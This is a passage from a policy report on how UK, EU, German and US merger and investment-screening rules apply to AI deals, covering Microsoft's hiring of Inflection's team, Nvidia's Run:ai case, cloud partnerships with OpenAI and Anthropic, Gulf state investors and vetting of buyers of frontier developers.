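Companies do not have to notify the CMA of a merger, and the agency's intelligence unit identified Microsoft's deal with Inflection itself. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the deal passes a size test. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It does not have to be a company, so the deal could still qualify even though Inflection continued to exist and Microsoft had bought no shares.

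To acquire an enterprise, a buyer must get more than "bare assets". The UK Supreme Court explained the difference in 2015, in a case about the ships and former crew of SeaFrance, a failed ferry company. A buyer has only bare assets if it could have got the same things by buying equipment and hiring staff separately. If it gains something extra because the assets already worked together, it may have acquired an enterprise.

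Microsoft argued that it had only bare assets.

| Microsoft's objection | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|
| Each employee chose to resign, and no offer depended on how many others accepted | The core team moved, and Microsoft made its offers only after securing the waiver |
| The license only protected the new employees from lawsuits if they used what they knew | Microsoft ended up with almost all the staff, their know-how and the right to use the technology |
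| Inflection kept Pi and its technology, and controlled their future | AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless an expert team keeps developing it |
| The staff now worked on Copilot, so Inflection's business had not continued inside Microsoft | The team carried on Inflection's work on consumer AI, and part of a business is enough |

The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the license. Microsoft had gained a group that had established projects and ways of working and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Assembling such a group from individual hires would have taken much longer.

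Microsoft's point about the labor market still has some force. Any three engineers who leave a company together share some know-how, and the Act sets no minimum size for an enterprise, so it is hard to say how small a team the CMA would still treat as one. The waiver is probably the best evidence that this was not ordinary recruitment, because an employer that hires a few people away from a competitor does not normally pay the competitor's shareholders for permission.

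The CMA's reading of the Act gives it a power over team hires that British ministers lack when they screen investments for security risks.

### How a small chatbot passed the size test

Inflection's British turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test instead. The companies had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in Britain between them, and the deal had to increase that share.

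The CMA counted visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024. It published only ranges.

| Chatbot | Share of British visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three | 60–70% |

Copilot and Pi together had at most 10 percent of visits. The deal met the share-of-supply test only because the CMA counted ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's, since Microsoft could influence OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The CMA also counted Pi's share as Microsoft's, although Pi's users had stayed with Inflection, because that share was the best available measure of what the team had been producing.

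Microsoft objected that the data left out mobile apps and chatbots inside other software. The CMA accepted that this made the figures unreliable as market shares but considered them good enough for a size test, because the missing services would have had to be enormous to bring the total below 25 percent. British law gives the CMA wide discretion over how it defines and measures a share of supply, which helps it review free products but makes the outcome hard for a startup's lawyers to predict.

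Since January 2025, Parliament has also allowed the CMA to review a deal if one company supplies at least 33 percent of a good or service in Britain and has more than £350 million in British turnover, provided the other company has some connection to the country. The two companies' products no longer have to overlap, so a dominant chatbot company that hired a team working on robots could face a review.

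In early 2026, however, the British government consulted on limiting the measures that the CMA can use in the share-of-supply test, to make the test more predictable. If the final list excluded measures such as web visits, the CMA could find it harder to review deals between companies that give their products away. The change needs legislation, which does not appear to be in force yet.

The CMA generally has four months to send a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal's completion or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later. In the Inflection case, the deadline moved to September 20, 2024, partly because the parties had not complied with formal demands for information. If Nvidia's deal with Groq closed on the day the companies announced it, the four months would normally have run out in late April 2026.

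### Why the CMA then cleared the deal

The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, after its first-stage review found no "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition. Such a prospect would have been enough to open an in-depth investigation.

The agency looked first at consumer chatbots. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 by visits, far behind the ninth. Its share barely changed in early 2024, while many competitors grew. It performed about as well as many of them on standard tests. Inflection thought Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart, but several competitors said other chatbots were good at this too, and most knew little about Pi. Microsoft regularly tracked other companies' products in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

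The CMA also considered the market for the underlying models, which Inflection had just begun offering to businesses. One potential customer thought OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, and another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out.

So the CMA could demand documents and question the companies, but it had no grounds to stop the deal. The decision is a warning that officials can examine such deals, but it gives little indication of how they would treat one involving a stronger startup. If Microsoft had hired the team behind one of the leading chatbots in the same way, the CMA could have used the same reasoning to establish jurisdiction and then found that the deal threatened competition.

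The CMA did not separately examine whether Microsoft gained by keeping Inflection's team away from other developers, a concern that economists have modeled as talent hoarding. It treated the team as central to Inflection's business when deciding whether it could review the deal, and two competitors named the engineers and leaders among Inflection's main strengths. But when deciding whether the deal did harm, the CMA looked mostly at how Inflection's products were doing. There is some evidence that hoarding would have failed in this case, because a person whose name the CMA withheld said that other teams were equally capable. The question would matter more with a rarer group of researchers.

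### The same deal in Brussels and Bonn

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies have enough turnover, and a startup with a free chatbot has very little. The Commission's other route was Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer a deal to it, and seven states did. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer and that consumers and businesses would have fewer chatbots to choose from.

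The European Court of Justice closed that route in a case about Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, which had bought Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. The deal was too small for review under the EU's rules or those of the states that referred it, but the Commission had encouraged such referrals since 2021. On September 3, 2024, the court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction, as Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) explains. Under the ruling, a state that has merger rules cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself.

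According to Weil's *Catch me if you can*, the judges were concerned about predictability and held that companies must be able to identify "easily and quickly" which authority to approach, and by when. They also found that Article 22 was meant to protect states with no merger control of their own and to save companies from filing in several countries, not to serve as a general remedy for thresholds that miss important deals.

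All seven states withdrew their requests about Inflection, and on September 18, a day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision (IEU Monitoring (2024)). The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the Commission nevertheless considered the agreements a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, because they had changed the structure of the market and left Inflection in a different line of business.

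Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then had to decide whether to review the deal under national law. It found that taking the workforce and the rights to use the main technology was a "de facto takeover" (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). The authority had not previously thought it could use merger control against team hires, according to a note from the University of Würzburg.

Germany has merger thresholds for both turnover and deal price, and the Inflection deal exceeded the price threshold of €400 million. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Germany's competition authority found that Inflection did not, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024).

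| Authority | Was the deal a merger? | Was it large enough to review? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Yes | Yes, because ChatGPT counted toward Microsoft's share | Cleared |
| European Commission | Yes | No, and the states withdrew their referrals | No decision |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes, in principle | No, because Inflection did too little business in Germany | No review |

All three authorities agreed that the deal was a merger, but only the British one could examine its effects. In the EU, the main obstacle for officials is therefore the startup's size. The deal's legal form matters less there than in the United States, though no EU court appears to have ruled on whether a license and job offers can count as a concentration.

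### Nvidia, Run:ai and call-in powers

Some countries let their competition authority call in a deal that falls below the normal thresholds. In Illumina, the court did not consider whether such a country could call in a deal and then refer it to Brussels.

Italy tried this within weeks. Nvidia was buying Run:ai for $700 million. The Israeli startup, whose software helps companies make better use of AI chips, had so little revenue that the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian thresholds. According to EU Reporter, Italy's authority can call in a smaller deal if it sees concrete risks to competition and certain other conditions are met. The authority ordered the companies to notify the deal in Italy and then referred it to the Commission.

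The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions on December 20, 2024. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, criticizes the clearance in its statement *European Commission*. The group had joined other organizations in asking for an in-depth investigation because it saw the deal as a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance in AI chips.

Nvidia sued the Commission in case T-15/25, even though the Commission had cleared its deal. Its main argument, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex, is that the Commission relied on Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". Nvidia argues that if a state can claim power over a deal after the companies have announced it, they can't predict who will review them any better than Illumina could. Nvidia also says Italy's request came too late, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation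 of the Run:ai Labs acquisition*.

The Commission's best answer is that Italy, unlike the states in the Illumina case, had power under its own law to review the deal. That fits the wording of the Illumina judgment, but Nvidia's argument better fits the judgment's reasoning, which put great weight on predictability. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the Italian call-in in Italy's courts (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). This suggests they may see the breadth of Italy's power as a matter for Italian judges, although questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the result.

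No judgment appears to be public as of early December 2026. Nvidia can keep Run:ai whatever the court decides, and the losing side could appeal.

If the Commission wins, one state with a call-in power could be enough to bring a deal like Inflection before it. If Nvidia wins, states could still call in deals but would have to review them separately. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, said this would create a "huge headache", with several authorities examining the same deal at different times (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). The case could also affect Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which may reach the Commission only through a referral.

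Nine EU countries have call-in powers: Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Gray said in June that another 12 were due to get them in coming years. That may be optimistic, since Weil's *Catch me if you can part II* lists proposals for new powers in only four countries (France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia) and names four more whose authorities are lobbying for them.

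According to Weil, the Commission has accepted no other referral based on a call-in since Run:ai. It has two other ways to reach small deals, both limited. In July 2025, the EU's General Court confirmed that Luxembourg, the only member state with no merger control, can still refer deals that it has no power to review. The companies in that case have appealed, and Luxembourg plans to adopt merger rules, which would close this route. Authorities can also treat a completed merger as an abuse of dominance if the buyer was already dominant. In November 2025, France imposed the first such fine, of only €50,000, on the medical booking company Doctolib.

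### Small startups and dominant buyers

Even if the Commission can review a deal, it may consider a startup with few customers unimportant, as the CMA did with Inflection. A recent judgment could make such deals easier to challenge in the EU. On September 9, 2026, the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block Booking, the hotel website, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that a merger can be unlawful because it helps a dominant company stay dominant, even if it adds only "a few tenths of a per cent" to that company's market share.

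Booking had 60 to 70 percent of its market in Europe, the same range as the combined share of ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi in Britain. An official who wanted to block a deal like Inflection's could argue that even a very small competitor matters when the buyer is that far ahead. But the chatbot market was much less settled than Booking's. ChatGPT's share of British visits fell into the 50–60 percent range between February and March 2024, and other services were growing. Schrepel considers the new principle narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

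The Commission's draft merger guidelines, published in April 2026, would also help officials object to deals that entrench a dominant company, but they would give more weight to efficiencies, meaning the benefits the companies expect from combining. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May call the draft a "recalibration" that deliberately turns toward innovation and investment.

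Buyers of AI teams could claim an obvious efficiency, because good researchers can do more with more computing power. The CMA heard a version of this argument about Inflection, whose former staff could continue their work with Microsoft's money. The Commission would have to judge whether the team could have found the money elsewhere, for example from investors or a smaller buyer. The final guidelines do not appear to be public yet. Guidelines explain how the Commission assesses deals it can already review, so they would not have given it power to review the Inflection deal.

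### What wider powers cost startups

Call-in powers make it harder for a startup to know whether it can sell. Founders and early investors often rely on a sale to a large company for their return, and a startup that is running out of money may not survive a long review. Closing quickly does not remove the risk, because a regulator may call in a completed deal. Denmark did this in August 2025 with Uber's purchase of the owner of the taxi company Dantaxi, and an in-depth inquiry began the following February.

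But officials have rarely used these powers. Gray said nearly every country with them, except Italy, had called in just one merger. The powers can also reduce the burden on other companies, because a government that can call in a worrying deal has less need to make everyone file. Ireland planned to raise its normal thresholds in July 2026, and Gray expected this to cut the roughly 100 mergers it reviews each year by about half.

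The uncertainty therefore falls mainly on startups that a dominant company wants to buy, and those are the deals most worth reviewing. For most founders, a call-in is too unlikely to be a good reason not to start a company. A few AI startups with exceptional teams have cause to worry, and they could reasonably ask for a short, fixed deadline after which no authority can intervene.

A threshold based on price would be more predictable than a call-in power, since both sides know what the buyer is paying. Germany's threshold has produced around 130 cases, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals, according to Noerr's *Aqui-hire*. Andreas Mundt, who heads the German authority, has proposed lowering the threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a startup's potential or future operations in Germany.

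The second change would matter more for AI, because the Inflection deal already met the price threshold. Most AI developers hope to sell their products worldwide, so nearly all of them could have future operations in Germany. Noerr warns that this would make it harder to predict when the rule applies. Officials could limit the problem by counting only operations that appear in the startup's written plans before the deal. They would also need to specify that payments for a license, a waiver and job offers all count toward the price, or companies could shift money between them to stay below the threshold.

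## Minority stakes and cloud partnerships

When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority measured Inflection's market, it counted ChatGPT's visitors as Microsoft's, although Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft had influence because it supplied much of OpenAI's money and nearly all of its computing power. The leading developers need so much of both that an investor can influence their plans without owning voting shares.

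### Three levels of influence

In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA distinguishes three levels of control. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the investor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy significantly, but not dictate it | A supplier of computing power that the developer could not quickly replace |
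| Practical ("de facto") control | Determine the company's policy without a majority of the votes | A 40 percent shareholder that always wins because few others vote |
| Legal control | Determine policy through a controlling interest | An owner of 51 percent of the votes |

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches material influence, and again when it moves up to a higher level of control. The line between the first two levels is not sharp, so officials look at how the relationship works in practice as well as what the contracts allow.

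A supply contract alone can give the supplier material influence if the developer depends on it. The CMA set out this approach in its review of Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, though Weil notes that the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no such influence over Mistral.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by late 2024. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since the first investment, and Microsoft acknowledged this during the inquiry. But nobody reviewed that investment at the time. The CMA's staff saw no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. When Microsoft briefed them about a further $10 billion in early 2023, it was too late to review the original investment, and they decided that Microsoft's influence probably dated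 from 2019 and had not risen to a new level.

The agency became interested again in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later, Microsoft said it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed it would hire any of them. On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced.

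The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organized the petition. Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA's reading of who was in charge is fair, but the episode is still worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's board for safety. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out once a large investor had offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

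Investigators also examined the ordinary running of the partnership:

- **Governance.** Microsoft had few formal rights beyond typical protections for investors. It gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. However, it talked regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and used its position as the largest funder to influence commercial policy.
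- **Computing.** Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years. This affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.
- **Technology.** Microsoft had an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from some exceptions, including for artificial general intelligence. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

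OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024, it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name, and gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. OpenAI was considering a restructuring by then, so it may have had reasons to emphasize Microsoft's power.

The evidence on the other side was that OpenAI had raised money from new investors, obtained a $4.4 billion credit line and made a deal with Apple. Microsoft also loosened its exclusivity in January 2025. It kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first, but it let OpenAI build extra capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training.

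On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not practical control. Because Microsoft had not gained a higher level of control, the partnership did not qualify for investigation under merger law, and the CMA did not have to decide whether it harmed competition. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that some changes to the partnership may have been a response to the 15-month inquiry. If so, the inquiry reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft even though it ended without a remedy.

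The decision exposes a gap in the British system. An investor can gain material influence over a startup when it is too small to attract attention, then add billions of dollars and an exclusive supply contract as the startup becomes a leading developer. Unless the investor gains practical control, officials may never get another chance to review its growing influence.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

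The CMA's two reviews of Anthropic's investors ended sooner. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it examined a $4 billion investment that could convert into nonvoting shares. Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider and had a right to consult its managers on significant business issues. The CMA's summary, but not its full decision, mentions that Anthropic also had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. Amazon could therefore affect who bought Anthropic without a vote on the sale.

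The CMA did not decide whether the partnership amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold at the time and the partnership did not meet the share of supply test.

In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had nonvoting shares, debt that could convert into more of them, and consultation rights, but no board seat. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and their internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google.

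Google's rights were in a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main investment contract. The companies signed the first version in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

### What the contracts contained

The most detailed public account of such contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff. The agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about the same three partnerships, which by then involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. The staff withheld many names and details, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right.

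| Type of term | What FTC staff found in at least one partnership |
|---|---|
| Money | A share of the developer's revenue as well as equity |
| Consultation | Advance notice of important decisions |
| Exclusivity | The developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud |
| Spending | The developer had to spend much of the investment on its partner's cloud |
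| Technology | Access to model specifications and development methods |
| Staff | Engineers from one company worked inside the other |
| Business data | Access to confidential financial information and customer numbers |

The spending commitments make the investment less risky for the cloud company, because much of the money comes back as revenue. One cloud provider noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

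The terms on technology and staff probably matter most for safety. One company called its embedded engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. Another cloud provider saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive, and one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". An investor with such rights can gain much of what it would get by buying the company, and keeps what it has learned if the partnership ends.

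The FTC report describes the terms as of September 2024 and includes some later public information. It does not assess whether any of the terms broke the law.

### The partnerships in 2026

OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft alone. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reports that Microsoft has also given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Amazon has become a major investor too, completing a $50 billion investment by late July for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

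But OpenAI and Microsoft still do a lot of business together. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion on that date (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent. Microsoft therefore has good reason not to cut OpenAI off.

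Amazon and Google remain Anthropic's largest outside investors but have no general voting rights. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which said it would invest up to $5 billion in return. Having more suppliers makes each one easier for Anthropic to replace, but Amazon and Microsoft now have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and could learn confidential information about both AI companies.

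Turnover would be much less likely to prevent the CMA from reviewing a new Amazon investment in Anthropic today. The turnover threshold has risen to £100 million, but Anthropic has grown much faster than the threshold. The CMA might then have to decide whether Amazon has influence over Anthropic, a question it left open in 2024.

### Foreign state money

Governments in the Gulf and Singapore have invested in all three leading developers that have raised large sums privately. The table below relies mainly on announcements by the companies and investors. It also includes SoftBank, a listed Japanese company, because its stake is large.

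| Investor | Developer | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | In February 2026, SoftBank expected its total investment to reach $64.6 billion, for about 13 percent |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Joined funding rounds at all three; the size of its stakes is undisclosed |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026; its own contribution is undisclosed |
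| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the same round; amount undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI | Joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 and xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026; amounts undisclosed |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | Joined a $6 billion round in December 2024; amount undisclosed |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Invested $3 billion in early 2026; its shares became SpaceX shares after the merger |

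None of these announcements mentions a state fund getting a board seat, a board observer or access to technical information. That is weak evidence that the funds lack these rights, because investors often put such terms in side letters. It is also mostly unclear what vetoes the funds have, or whether they can sell their shares to another government.

No CFIUS filing for any of these stakes appears to be public. The funds may have filed confidentially, or they may not have needed to file, since CFIUS generally cannot review a noncontrolling stake that comes with no special access or involvement. The public therefore cannot tell whether the government approved these investments or never reviewed them.

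Some of the investors are also the developers' business partners. MGX was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, along with SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The Emirati national security adviser chairs both MGX and G42, which is building a large data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use. Humain has agreed to develop a data center in Saudi Arabia with xAI. A developer that quarreled with one of these investors could lose computing capacity as well as future funding.

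### How Anthropic chose its investors

Developers can also reject investors themselves. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, it owned a large stake in Anthropic, bought for $500 million. Its bankruptcy managers put the stake, by then about 8 percent, up for sale in 2024 to repay customers. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and its executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report relayed by The Block. The founders were largely uninvolved in the sale but had kept a right to vet buyers, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

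CryptoSlate attributes the decision partly to Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record. But Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was still a potential buyer, and one of its companies later bought about $500 million of the shares. American officials were worried about Emirati companies' links to China at the time, so the choice doesn't seem to follow a consistent principle. The shares had no voting rights, which may have made the Emirati purchase easier to accept.

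Anthropic became more open to Gulf money a year later. In July 2025, Wired published parts of a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the region. He argued that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that capital. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

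Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centers there, which he still opposed because they could give authoritarian governments control over powerful AI. The distinction is reasonable, since a shareholder cannot seize model weights it has no access to. But he acknowledged that investors could gain some "soft power" from Anthropic's hope that they would invest again. His answer was to take the money Anthropic could get without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any.

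Qatar's fund invested that September, and MGX invested the following February. Now that Anthropic is public, a Saudi fund could buy its shares on Nasdaq. Those shares would carry voting rights, unlike the ones Anthropic kept Saudi buyers from purchasing in 2024.

### Is money without votes harmless?

The case for nonvoting capital is strong when an investor provides only money. Such an investor cannot elect directors, dismiss managers, or take back what it paid for its shares. If it dislikes a decision, it can usually only complain or sell. Developers with many investors can also ignore any one of them more easily, as the CMA found with Google and Anthropic. A cautious developer that refuses such money might also fall behind less careful competitors.

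The opposing argument is that the prospect of future funding influences a developer more than money it has already received. A developer that expects to need another $10 billion within a year has a reason to avoid upsetting whoever might provide it, even if nobody makes a threat. This influence is hard to detect because managers may drop an idea before the investor hears about it, so the CMA's search of internal documents could miss such cases.

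An investor can also gain influence from what it knows. Amazon had no general vote at Anthropic when it warned officials about Fable, which led to the June 2026 letter. Reporting a serious flaw was probably right, and an outsider could have done it. But a major investor and cloud partner is more likely to find such flaws, and officials are more likely to listen to it.

Nonvoting shares are therefore fairly harmless on their own, but much riskier when the holder also supplies something the developer cannot easily replace. A state fund that contributes 2 percent of a funding round has little leverage. If the same government also hosts a fifth of the developer's computing capacity, it could have a great deal of leverage, most of which a review limited to the shares would miss.

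## Whether vetting buyers keeps dangerous capability from unsuitable owners

Investment screening exists to examine buyers like the Gulf state funds that have put money into Anthropic and xAI. It does not cover an American buyer who cares little about safety, though such a buyer could do as much harm with a dangerous model.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause harm on a very large scale. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, addresses models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could conduct a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or give someone expert-level help to make a biological weapon. The security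 flaws that Anthropic's Mythos 5 found suggest the cyberattack risk is no longer hypothetical.

### Five kinds of unsuitable owner

The table below assumes that each buyer wants control of an American developer and can afford it.

| Buyer | Investment screening (CFIUS) | Merger review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | Can review the purchase; the president can block it | Considers only competition | Stopped |
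| A front for a hostile state | Has the same powers, once officials know who is behind the buyer | Considers only competition | Stopped only if officials find out |
| A criminal | Covers foreign buyers only | Considers only competition | An American criminal passes |
| A reckless operator | Covers foreign buyers only, and has no risk category for unsafe releases | Considers only competition | An American operator passes |
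| Someone gathering too much power | Covers foreign buyers only | Can object if the deal adds to the buyer's power in a market | Stopped only if the deal harms competition |

Export controls add little to buyer vetting. Model weights are no longer on the control list, and an American owner who keeps a model inside the United States and away from foreign staff isn't exporting anything.

A hostile government that bid openly would probably fail, because CFIUS can review any foreign purchase of control before the buyer gets access to the weights. CFIUS cannot review the purchase of a small stake with no special rights, but such a stake would not give the buyer access to the weights either. A hostile government would have a better chance if it bought through someone else and concealed its involvement.

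CFIUS has the same powers over a front as over the government behind it, but officials have to discover the connection. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, shows how difficult this can be. Iqbaljit Kahlon, a longtime investor in SpaceX, testified in a Delaware lawsuit that the company found it "acceptable" for Chinese investors to buy in through offshore vehicles, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The previously known Chinese investors held their stakes through funds run by middlemen, ProPublica explains, so a list of SpaceX's shareholders would normally show only the funds.

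That does not show that these investors were acting for the Chinese government. ProPublica examined one ledger in which the stakes were tiny percentages of SpaceX, and Senator Warren's office (2026) saw no indication of whether Chinese investors held enough to influence the company. But a hostile government could use the same arrangement to hide at least a small stake, though a purchase of the whole company would be harder to hide.

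American officials also have less information about shell companies than Congress intended. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies would never again have to report their true owners to the department's financial crimes unit. The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, plans to delete what US persons have already reported. New York's attorney general and 20 others have sued. *New York joins lawsuit challenging federal company ownership disclosure rollback* (2026) reports their claim that more than 99.9 percent of the companies the law would otherwise cover are now exempt.

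New York will soon collect some ownership information of its own. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, a large, privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more. A government fund with 8 percent of OpenAI would appear in the filing, but the same fund with 8 percent of Anthropic would not. Federal securities rules do separately require large holders of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. A developer may also not know who is behind a fund that invests in it.

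The New York disclosure rule does not let the state refuse an owner. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, and the fine for failing to correct false information is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Criminals are less likely buyers, because few could afford a frontier developer and most would find it cheaper to steal a model or pay for access. CFIUS could treat a foreign criminal group as a security threat, but neither CFIUS nor the antitrust agencies would ask whether an American buyer was a criminal. Prosecutors can seize assets bought with the proceeds of crime, but they have to build a case first, and by then the owner may have copied the weights.

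A reckless buyer might have made their money honestly and have no criminal record, but think safety testing is a waste of time. If the buyer is American and has no competing product, the deal will normally pass. The parties would have to notify the antitrust agencies of a large purchase, but officials would have no legal reason to stop it if it did not threaten competition.

Merger review is somewhat better at stopping people who gather too much power, though it considers only market power. The government would have a strong case if the owner of one frontier developer tried to buy another. It would find it much harder to object to someone buying a frontier model who owned a television network, a satellite system and a private security company. SpaceX's merger with xAI was of this general type, and the companies probably did not have to file for merger review.

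### Elon Musk's bid for OpenAI

On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.375 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*, reports that the group included xAI and expected to pay entirely in cash. Sam Altman rejected the offer on social media the same day, but the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which unanimously turned the offer down four days later.

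Musk's bid for OpenAI may not have been serious. His lawyers said it was, but also said he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped its conversion to a for-profit company (The Washington Times, 2025). The board replied that this condition showed the offer was "not a bid at all" (The Star, *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer*, 2025). OpenAI later sued Musk over what it called a sham bid, and in August 2025 a judge let those claims proceed (The Star, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). The case is still useful because several authorities could have stopped a sale if the board had agreed to one.

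| Who could have stopped the sale | Grounds | Would Musk's attitude to safety have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The sale would not serve the charity's mission, or the price was too low | Yes |
| The attorneys general of Delaware and California, through the courts | The sale would misuse charitable assets | Probably, because safety is part of the mission |
| The FTC or the Justice Department | The sale would reduce competition between OpenAI and xAI | No |
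| CFIUS | A foreign backer would gain control or certain rights | No, unless it bore on a foreign backer's threat to national security |

A nonprofit cannot be sold to a person or a for-profit company, but its assets can. The law professor Jill Horwitz explains in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) that the board decides on such a sale, and that state attorneys general and courts get involved when it is as large as the one Musk proposed.

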